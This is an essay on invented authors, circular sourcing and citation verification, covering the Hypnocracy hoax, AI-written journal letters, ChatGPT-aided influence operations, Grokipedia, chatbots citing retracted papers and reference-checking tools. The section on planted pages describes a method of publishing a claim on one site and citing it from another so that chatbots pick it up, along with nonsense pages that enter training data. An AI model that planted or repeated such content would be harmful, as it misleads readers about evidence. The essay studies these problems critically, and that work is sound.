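An *argument* gives readers reasons they can assess for themselves, while *testimony* relies on the speaker having been in a position to know. Gosset's mathematics is an argument, so anyone with the training can check it without knowing who he was. A doctor's report that 12 patients recovered is testimony, and if the doctor doesn't exist, readers have no reason to believe that the patients exist. Claims about data or personal experience need someone who can answer questions, produce records and lose their reputation if the claims are false.

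Most scholarly writing mixes argument with reported facts. Even a philosophical essay that is mainly argument usually reports some facts, and readers trust the author to have chosen them fairly. Readers who know that an author works for a tobacco company can allow for possible bias. An invented author gives readers no reason to trust an argument's factual premises and may hide who wanted them to accept its conclusion, though this doesn't make the argument invalid.

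### Jianwei Xun and "Hypnocracy"

In January 2025 the Italian publisher Tlon released *Ipnocrazia* (*Hypnocracy*), a book about Donald Trump, Elon Musk and the manipulation of reality. Its thesis is that power no longer needs to suppress the truth, because it can multiply competing stories until people don't know what to believe. The book was credited to Jianwei Xun, whose profile on Academia.edu, a site where scholars share papers, described a philosopher born in Hong Kong who had studied in Dublin and spent years advising global institutions. Limón (2025) reported in the El País article *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist* that Xun and his biography were invented.

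The book's real author was Andrea Colamedici, an Italian essayist and co-founder of Tlon, who appeared in it only as the translator. He explained his method in La Nación's *El filósofo inventado con IA que fue un éxito editorial* (2025). He started from ideas in his own earlier books, asked the AI models Claude and ChatGPT to challenge them, and then argued at length with both models about each other's positions. By the end, he could not say whether some of the ideas were his or the models'.

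Colamedici said he had no particular commercial ambitions, and the first printing was 70 numbered copies. According to "El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA" in *El Cronista*, the book then went through three reprints in a month, and the French newspaper *Le Figaro* interviewed Xun. On 14 February Gianluca Misuraca, an executive at the company Inspiring Futures, presented the idea of hypnocracy at a round table on AI and democracy in Cannes. *El País* covered the discussion in March. The journal *Le Grand Continent* printed an essay by Xun. Emilio Carelli, director of the Italian magazine *L'Espresso*, said that academics at the business school HEC Paris had cited the book in scientific articles.

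Cimatti (2025), reviewing the book in *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia*, came close to discovering that Xun was invented. The book describes an experiment in which researchers in Berlin, led by a Marcus Heidemann, spread a story about a philosophical work by a nonexistent Japanese academic. Cimatti found no trace online of the experiment or of Heidemann. He concluded that Xun was playing with his readers, but did not ask whether Xun himself existed. The invented biography even shaped how Cimatti understood the book, since he suggested that Xun could see the modern world so candidly because he came from outside Western culture.

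It had much less effect on his opinion of the thesis, which he thought was not really original and compared to Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man*. In *Authored Intelligence*, written after the exposure, Cooley (2025) considered the thesis familiar from Jean Baudrillard's 1981 work. The two reviewers came to similar views of the argument, although only the first believed Xun was real.

Sabina Minardi, a journalist at *L'Espresso*, exposed Xun as an invention after trying several times to interview him and eventually getting a confession from Colamedici. *L'Espresso* published the story on 4 April 2025. According to Le Grand Continent's *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025), Le Grand Continent also revealed Xun's identity that day, in an interview in which "Xun" described himself as a device. El País removed its March article.

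Colamedici says he always intended the book as an experiment that would demonstrate its own thesis. The Berlin story supports this claim, since it describes almost exactly what he was doing and looks like a deliberate clue. But he confessed only after a journalist had gone looking for Xun, so it is hard to know when he would otherwise have done so. The bixonimania preprints contained much clearer warnings.

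He also insists that the book's ideas are as good as they were before. Carelli asked whether it matters that AI helped to write a book that started a serious debate. It matters little for the general thesis but a great deal for the Berlin experiment, because readers have only Xun's word that it took place. *Trump Is the Greatest Hypnotist of Our Time*, an essay published under Xun's name in the Canadian magazine *The Walrus* in January 2026, opens with the same experiment and gives a date, December 2023, and a real university, the Freie Universität Berlin. Readers who know about Xun may take this as part of the performance, but others will see a respected magazine reporting a study for which there is no known evidence.

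Scholars have since discussed the affair more than the theory. In *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, an article in the philosophy journal *Filozofia*, Capra (2026) states that Xun "does not exist" and treats the book as an experiment led by Colamedici. He uses it to ask whether AI alienates people from writing, and doesn't rely on Xun as an authority. He writes that he had not yet come across an academic article on the case. His bibliography lists the book under "Xun, J. (2025)" without noting that the author is fictitious. This is a normal way to cite a book, but software that collects only reference lists would record Xun as an ordinary philosopher.

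Capra argues that the revelation turned the book into a demonstration of its own claims. This is partly true, since the affair shows that conference speakers and newspapers will discuss an author whom nobody has met. But it is not evidence for the book's larger claim that modern power keeps whole populations in a kind of trance.

### Letters to the editor

Most journals publish short letters that comment on recent papers. Readers trust a letter's author to know the field and describe the literature correctly, even though a letter is mostly argument and its author's identity should in principle hardly matter.

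In 2025, the *New England Journal of Medicine* sent the malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour a letter submitted in response to his article on treating malaria with the drug ivermectin, so that he could reply. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications*, the letter criticised him for ignoring an important paper that supposedly showed that mosquitoes become resistant to ivermectin. It also cited a second paper as evidence that ivermectin does not control malaria. Chaccour had written both papers, and neither showed what the letter claimed.

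Both papers existed, so a database search would have revealed nothing wrong. Chaccour spotted the citation diversion at once because he knew what he had written. An editor would have had to read both papers to spot it, and Chaccour might have had to as well if the letter had cited someone else's work.

The letter's author, a physician, had published no letters in 2024 and 84 in 2025, on 58 topics. Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues investigated whether this was unusual by analysing the records of more than 730,000 letters in PubMed from 2005 to September 2025 (*Robot pen pals*, preprint, November 2025). They found surges in the number of letters in 2013, 2020 and 2023. They attribute the first to a change in indexing. The second came with the pandemic, and the third just after the release of ChatGPT.

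The growth was especially strong in a small group called "prolific debutantes". These authors' collective output was in the bottom 5% from 2005 to 2022 and in the top 5% from 2023 to 2025. Their additional letters largely displaced those of other writers, as one would expect if journals have limited space for letters. One author published no letters in 2023 and 234 in 2024.

A group chosen for moving from the bottom to the top will show a dramatic rise in any period, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about AI. Two measures of inequality that cover all the authors provide better evidence. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone writes the same number of letters, to nearly 1, when one person writes almost all of them. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the authors' shares. It is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 if ten people write one letter each, and 0.5² + 5 × 0.1²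 = 0.30 if one person writes five of the ten letters and five others write one each. Both measures began to rise sharply in 2023.

This pattern suggests a few people had found a much faster way to produce letters. Chatbots are the obvious candidate, given the timing and the range of subjects, and Chaccour and colleagues say the growth "seems attributable" to them. But publication counts can't show how anyone wrote a particular letter. Some of the growth could come from employers giving more credit for letters, or from authors sharing the work and all signing the result. Using a chatbot also doesn't make a letter wrong, since an expert may use one only to improve the English.

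*An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing* (Morley, Kost and colleagues, 2025), by the editors of the medical education journal *PRiMER*, examines a single submitted letter that criticised a recent article for limitations the article's authors had already acknowledged. The letter writers declared that they had not used generative AI. Three detection programs estimated that between 46% and 100% of the text was machine-generated, a range so wide that it mainly shows how unreliable such programs are. A better reason for suspicion is that the letter writers' public profiles listed nearly 100 highly critical letters across many fields.

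Morley and colleagues suspect that the letters were meant to lengthen a CV, because most biomedical journals index letters as publications. They point out that every paper has flaws, so a program can always find something to criticise. An unjustified letter may make readers distrust a sound paper, and large numbers of such letters make genuine warnings harder to find.

Suppose experts write critical letters about 30% of seriously flawed papers and 10% of sound ones. A critical letter then triples the odds that a paper is flawed. Now suppose chatbot users also write letters about 30% of all papers, chosen at random. The share of papers with at least one letter rises to 51% of the flawed ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) and 37% of the sound ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). A letter now multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. Readers who can't tell the two kinds of letter apart lose most of the information the experts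 provided.

Journals do not treat letters purely as arguments either. Retraction Watch's *A student claimed to have a Ph.D. in at least eight letters* describes a master's student who published at least 35 letters in a year, on subjects from breast cancer to intensive care. Two journals retracted letters by him because of the false degree, without objecting to their content. Any sound criticism in the letters remains sound without the degree, but the letters were also testimony that a trained researcher thought the criticisms important, and that testimony was false.

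### Front institutes and invented commentators

Political campaigns also use invented experts. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two campaigns whose organisers had used ChatGPT. One, which OpenAI attributes to Russian operators, ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank with an invented leader. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people who apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing whom they were working for.

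Most of what the centre published seems to have been original work by these employees. A reader who investigated them would have found real researchers. The deception was about who had hired them and why, so checking that an author exists does not expose it.

The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated its impact at 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, while most campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2. The main evidence for the rating is about forgeries and staged events, with little about the think tank's research. For example, the Bolivian government issued a denial after a faked recording about the water supply in La Paz.

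A school event in Peru had the widest reach. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The journalists reported a real event but gave readers a false impression of who was behind it.

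OpenAI's evidence includes the operators' reports to their superiors, in which the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Official denials and news stories are better evidence of reach because outsiders can check them, but they don't show how many people believed the claims.

The other campaign, which apparently originated in Iran, used seven invented journalists to place articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles, including reprints, published under their names between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized. NPR reports that the Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Daily Kos carried one author's posts in a section where anyone can publish without review.

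OpenAI rated this campaign's impact at 4. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. A commentary on the war may contain a good argument, whoever wrote it. The false names matter mainly because readers who thought the writers were independent journalists could not take into account the interests of whoever had paid for the articles. OpenAI could not identify the client either, though it thought the work resembled a commercial contractor's.

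Another front organization borrowed the names of real scholars. The International Burke Institute, supposedly an expert community in Israel, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute also listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere.

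Some of the copies named the wrong authors. The website credited an article on migration policy to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. OpenAI interprets such errors as attempts to hide where the articles came from. In this case a mix-up seems at least as likely, since one of the article's three real authors is Kate Hooper.

The genuine scholarship copied onto the website made it look respectable. The institute could then present its own index of national "sovereignty", which favoured Russia, alongside sound articles. Those articles were not evidence for the index, but they may have made it seem more credible. The effect was probably small, because the institute's accounts had few subscribers and its posts had few views. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, considers it an open question whether such influence campaigns change public opinion at all.

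## Wikipedia, search engines and chatbots as sources for experts

Outside their speciality, experts look things up much as everyone else does, using Wikipedia, a search engine or a chatbot. All three repeat what other people have published, and those people may have taken a claim from Wikipedia or a chatbot. An expert who checks the claim then finds what looks like confirmation.

### How a claim becomes its own source

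On Wikipedia, circular sourcing, in which a repetition of a claim passes for confirmation of it, usually happens in three steps:

1. Someone adds a statement to an article without giving a source.
2. A journalist or author copies the statement without mentioning Wikipedia.
3. An editor who wants a source for the statement finds that publication and cites it.

The article now has a respectable reference, although nobody has found any evidence.

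In July 2008 an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a joke. British newspapers and a book from the University of Chicago Press went on to use the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited a 2010 piece in the *Telegraph* as evidence for it. By then people really were calling the animal that, so the claim had become partly true.

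In February 2012, British students edited Wikipedia's article on toasters to say that a friend of theirs, Alan MacMasters, had invented the electric toaster in 1893. A year later, one of them created an article about the imaginary inventor and embellished it over the following years. Several newspapers and organisations repeated the story before the hoax was exposed in July 2022.

### Wikipedia's influence on scientific papers

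Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether researchers pick up ideas from the encyclopedia. Popular topics attract both Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, so a simple comparison could not settle the question, and they ran a randomised experiment instead, which Zastrow (2017) described in *Nature*. They commissioned PhD students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, published a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest. They then examined the wording of later journal papers and concluded that putting an idea into a Wikipedia article leads scientists to use it more.

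Thompson welcomes this because Wikipedia articles can serve as free review articles that editors keep up to date. The students had presumably written competent articles, so the experiment did not test whether errors also spread this way. I expect plausible errors do, since a chemist who consults Wikipedia on an unfamiliar topic would have trouble noticing them.

### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

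Wikipedia also cites research that journals have retracted. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. For 336 of them, the Wikipedia article mentioned the retraction from the start. Editors added another 608 before the journal retracted the paper, and 237 afterwards without any warning in the text.

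By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of these 845 problematic citations and added a warning to 103. The other 278 (33%) remained uncorrected. The median time to correction was about 3.7 years, but ranged by field from 228 days in the physical sciences to five years in the health sciences and more than seven in the life sciences.

Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if it disappeared or the main text carried a warning, so some of the 278 may have a notice in the reference list, which many readers never look at. Retracted papers are also a tiny part of what Wikipedia cites. In a separate dataset, Shi and colleagues found 538 retracted papers and about 1.6 million others. But retracted health research was over three times as likely to appear on Wikipedia as other health research, perhaps because striking medical claims attract attention and scrutiny.

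The number of people who had worked on a page had no clear relation to how fast it was corrected, and citations of highly cited papers lasted longer. RetractionBot, a program that adds notices to reference lists, seems more useful than having more editors. Once it had flagged a citation, editors corrected the text at 2.3 times the rate for unflagged citations. The study was observational, so the bot may not have caused all of that difference.

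### Wikipedia's defences

Wikipedia's main defence is its sourcing rules, summarised in *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025). Editors may not add their own unpublished analysis, readers must be able to trace information to a reliable published source, and a guideline explains how to judge which sources are reliable.

Editors also maintain a list of sources whose reliability they have often discussed. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the list covers 880 web domains and sorts them into categories such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". Editors don't enforce it strictly. About 2.9% of the English edition's citations go to generally unreliable sources and 0.04% to blacklisted ones.

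In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some machine-written articles immediately, without the usual week of discussion. The rule applies if something on the page shows that nobody reviewed the text, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that don't exist.

These defences work best against statements with no source or an obviously bad one. They are weak against circular sourcing, because a newspaper that copied Wikipedia is still a published source with an editor and a good reputation. The coati's false nickname came closer to satisfying the rules once the *Telegraph* printed it. The deletion rule would not have applied either, since a person wrote the nickname and added it to an existing article.

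### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, on 27 October 2025. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 entries within three days and compared them with the matching Wikipedia articles.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
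| Citations of "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations of "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The last row partly reflects the length of Grokipedia's articles, since a longer article has more chances to cite a bad source. The categories are Wikipedia's own, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. But ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result, with high-quality domains receiving 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Most citations on both sites go to domains that neither system rates.

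Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,050 links from Grokipedia to conversations with Grok, the model that writes the encyclopedia. In one conversation, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok's answer described some of the claims as solid and others as speculative. Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cited this conversation as the source for a sentence about his time as prime minister. Such links are rare, at roughly one in 40,000 citations.

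Grokipedia copied much of its text from Wikipedia, so a reader who checks one encyclopedia against the other may be comparing two copies of the same text. About 56% of Grokipedia's entries acknowledged the copying, but others with identical passages did not. For example, both encyclopedias' articles on an Indian power station contain the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", but Grokipedia's doesn't credit Wikipedia.

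Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, using data from September 2026. Academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to posts, personal blogs and other user-generated content was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. The lower academic share on Grokipedia seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains than among Wikipedia's. The most likely reason is that Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic, whereas counting domains misses it. The samples and dates also differ.

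An AI model classified the sources, and when a second model disagreed with it, human coders often disagreed with each other too. The categories also describe types of source rather than their quality. A government statistic can be better evidence than a journal article, so a lower share of academic sources doesn't prove that Grokipedia is less accurate.

### Chatbots and retracted papers

A retracted paper can reach a chatbot through its training data or a search, and the retraction warning can be lost in either case.

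Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts for training language models, and found about 12,200, nearly a third. In a sample, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. An AI model did almost all of the reading and checking, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools, but he published the full readings for others to check.

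Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. These had received a great deal of attention online, and journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 12%. Even when the models were right, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. They falsely claimed that a sound paper had been retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers.

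Search helps, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five requests correctly for eight papers, followed by Claude 3.5 with seven and Gemini 2.5 with six. Three tools designed for researchers, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

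The scoring was strict, since calling a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. More worryingly, when asked for a topic overview with no mention of retraction, each tool included between two and eight of the 15 papers without a warning.

Other tests vary widely:

- **Stem cells.** In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked one question about each of 93 retracted papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek based one. DeepSeek was not necessarily more careful, because ChatGPT was also better at identifying the paper behind each question.
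- **Quality ratings.** GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), none of the reports mentioned a retraction or a concern about reliability.
- **Medical imaging.** A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a study by Gu and colleagues, in which GPT-4o referred to retracted papers in answers to five of 21 questions and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as finding unflagged retracted work in more than 70% of prompts. Both accounts are second-hand, and at least one of them seems to be wrong.

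All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often the newest chatbots make the same mistake. They do suggest that marking retractions in paper titles would help. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, found that the research tool Undermind could detect a retraction when the title in its records included the word "RETRACTED", but not otherwise.

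Gracia found a similar pattern with 59 corrected errors in European Union law. He gave five models the original passage alongside the corrected one and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the correction 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but chatbots often lack this information.

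### Planted and machine-written pages

Anyone can also put a false claim online for chatbots to find. The blog posts about bixonimania probably reached chatbots' answers this way. *GEO-Flag* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which an operator publishes a claim on one website and cites it from another. The link works and the cited page supports the claim, so a reader who checks both will find nothing wrong unless they ask who made the page and why.

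A chatbot can cite an unreliable source even if nobody planted it. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Detection software classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The figure depends on the software, and an AI-generated page can be accurate. Still, it means a chatbot's source may be another chatbot's answer, which would make circular sourcing hard to spot.

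Planted text can enter training data too, though filters remove most of it. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes, which traps AI companies' text-collecting software in an endless maze of nonsense pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages from one such maze in FineWeb, a large public training collection. The web archive behind FineWeb had captured 36 of them in the two periods examined. One survived the filtering, with nonsense about "the Red Sox against the Dutch" and the population of Las Vegas. One page among more than 443 million is unlikely to affect a model, but a filter that let this page through would have little chance of stopping a well-written falsehood.

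### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may have passed from scanned papers to language models and then into journals. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) trace it to two unrelated errors. In one, software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s ignored the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right.

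The second was probably a mistranslation. Two papers by Iranian researchers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in their English captions and abstracts. The researchers almost certainly meant *scanning* electron microscopy, a standard technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper and reported it on PubPeer that November. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review and other problems. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

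One paper that used the phrase, published by Elsevier in 2024, was about cellulose made by bacteria. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the journal's editor defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The editor's defense gave a meaningless phrase a definition and an expert's backing before Elsevier issued a correction.

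Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, the public web archive, as the most likely source.

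This shows that the models' training data included the faulty text, but not that the models put the phrase into the later papers. A model may complete a snippet from its training data without using the phrase in new text. GPT-3 came out in 2020, too late to explain the papers from 2017 and 2019. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, suspects that a model picked up the phrase and that a network of authors then copied one another's text. Plagiarism alone could have produced many of the 22 papers.

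The phrase is now hard to remove from training data. A filter that deleted every page containing it would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

### Telling a loop from repetition

When a claim is repeated in the ordinary way, a reader can follow the references back to where it started and assess the evidence, even if that evidence is poor, as with the 1980 letter on opioids. When sources cite each other in a loop, the references lead back to the claim without reaching an observation, an experiment or a document.

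Circular citation between Wikipedia and newspapers can also make a reader increasingly confident in a claim. Someone who finds a Wikipedia statement repeated in a newspaper may believe it more, and more still after seeing that Wikipedia cites a newspaper for it. If the newspapers copied the statement from Wikipedia, neither discovery adds any evidence, just as copied citations add none.

The most useful check is to compare dates. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so a reader can look up when a sentence first appeared. If the sentence is older than the source cited for it, as with the coati's nickname, it can't have come from that source. This doesn't prove a loop, because editors often add good sources to old statements. The reader still has to find out whether the later source is based on independent research. If it cites nothing for the claim and the reader finds no mention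 older than the Wikipedia sentence, a loop is likely, though an old printed book may never appear in an online search.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared facts. Two writers might independently report when a power station opened, but they are unlikely to make the same grammatical slip in an otherwise identical sentence. Simkin and Roychowdhury's study of misprinted references relied on the same reasoning. This check cannot detect a copy without distinctive mistakes.

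Chatbots are harder to investigate because there is usually no public record of where an answer came from. A reader can open the pages a chatbot cites and check their dates and authors, but asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems. In Thelwall's test, all three models gave the same verdict on 139 of the 161 retracted papers, when about 99 would be expected if their answers were independent. For 125 of those papers, all three failed to recognise the retraction.

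## Checks before publication

Tracing a claim to its source is slow for readers. Authors, reviewers and publishers could do much of this work before the claim appears in print, but in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of researchers admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they do not inspect references thoroughly. About 70% strongly supported automated checks. These figures are rough because only 94 people gave usable answers.

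### Looking up every reference

An *existence check* tests whether a cited work exists as described. A program splits each reference into title, authors, journal, year and identifiers, then searches for the work in indexes such as OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Crossref, the registry where many publishers record their DOIs. It compares the reference with the closest record and flags a poor match. The check can stop a claim from being published if its only support is a work that doesn't exist.

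Current tools find most bad references but also flag many good ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms (20) but missed 15 problematic references. The references came from only three documents, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with a larger sample.

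Citation checkers can flag real works because software misreads a PDF, an index lacks the work, or the title changed between preprint and journal publication. Tay ran a checker on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for researchers. It marked seven as especially suspicious, but all seven were real, and some had no DOI in the exported record.

Language models can also judge references, though early results were poor. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, to classify 100 references as valid or invalid. Half were valid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Baidu's ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, by calling almost everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

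That result covers only those models on one small test. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested newer models on genuine references and on copies with a deliberate error. GPT-5.5 accepted 94% of the genuine references and caught 97% of the faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 87% of the faulty ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 46%. The two tests used different references, so easier material may explain some of the apparent progress.

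Li and colleagues' system, CiteTracer, first searches a store of verified references, then links in the entry, then eight scholarly databases and finally the open web. It compares each field separately and has a third verdict for cases that the evidence can't settle. It missed two of 1,156 faulty entries and wrongly called 34 of 1,023 genuine ones hallucinated. When it had to read the references from a PDF, it wrongly flagged 69 of 1,015.

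CiteTracer also flagged 97.1% of 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated. This shows that it works on real fabrications, but the set contained no genuine references, so this test couldn't measure how often it flags those by mistake. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker caught 94 of the 100 known fabrications from NeurIPS 2025, but leaves measuring the false-positive rate for later work.

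Wholly invented references are easier to catch than real ones with a wrong detail. In *CiteCheck*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) started from 982 real physics references, left about a third unchanged, corrupted details in another third and turned the rest into fabrications. Their system's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 98.3 out of 100 on the fabrications and 81.7 on real papers with a wrong detail. Adding web search, without the rest of the CiteCheck system, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score from 68.7 to 81.2.

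Test references made from clean database records can make a citation checker look much better than it is. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 genuine references in an artificial test set, but 1,379 of 2,889 in a set from real manuscripts. The paper defends the artificial set on the grounds that the commercial checker GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both. But whether a checker is usable depends on its false alarms, and GPTZero's rate of false alarms on genuine references rose from 17% in the artificial set to 47% in the real one.

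In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared 13 tools for checking references and found that the share of genuine references wrongly flagged ranged from 4% to 70%. When they let Claude Sonnet 4.6 look references up in databases, its false alarms more than tripled, because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match. Every index has gaps, so a real paper is often missing from one of them. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if all the indexes lack it or a record contradicts it, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

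Their results also depend on details that conference organizers might overlook. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of genuine references in the main test and 76% in a set of papers from 2024 and 2025, most of them too new to be in its training data.

### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false flags when fabrications are rare. Suppose 0.2% of references are fabricated, and a tool catches 95% of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly accepts 99% of genuine references (its *specificity*). Among 100,000 references, it will flag 190 of the 200 fabricated ones and 998 of the 99,800 genuine ones, so 16% of its 1,188 flags are correct. A paper with 50 genuine references has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of receiving at least one false flag.

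A specificity of 99% is generous compared with the benchmarks. The last column below applies each tool's measured rates to a literature where 0.2% of references are bad.

| Tool | Test | Bad references caught | Genuine references flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues, real manuscripts | 78% | 48% | 0.3% |
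| CiteAudit's own system | Shi and colleagues, real manuscripts | 95% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Kim and colleagues | 91% | 15% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kim and colleagues | 48% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| CiteTracer | Li and colleagues | 99.8% | 3% | 6% |

These tests count a real work with a wrong author or year as a bad reference. Such errors are more common than outright fabrication, so an editor who also wants to catch them would find more of the flags useful than the last column suggests.

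Xu and colleagues did far better when they audited conference papers. Their software's flags were correct 29% of the time, and it wrongly flagged only about 0.08% of genuine references. At that rate, a paper with 50 genuine references would have a 4% chance of a false flag. The software compared only titles, tolerated small differences, and searched Google Scholar and the open web before flagging a reference.

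However, a title check misses references that pair a real title with invented authors, like some of the chimeric references in İlter's audit. The software could also have missed many times more invalid references than it caught. Xu and colleagues found no errors in 400 of the references it had accepted, but a sample of that size can only show that the error rate is probably below 0.75%, and they had found invalid references at a rate of 0.03%.

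An editor could also act only on papers with three or more flags. With the 99% tool, a sound paper with 50 references has a 1.4% chance of getting that many false flags, if the errors are independent. But more than 90% of the affected papers in the NeurIPS and biomedical audits had only one or two fabricated references, so this rule would let most of them through.

A second check of the flagged references is more promising. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 95% of the references that failed both would be fabricated. In practice, the mistakes are related, because an old book or a paper in a small regional journal may be missing from every index. The second check should therefore work differently from the first. The simplest is to ask the author for a copy of the work.

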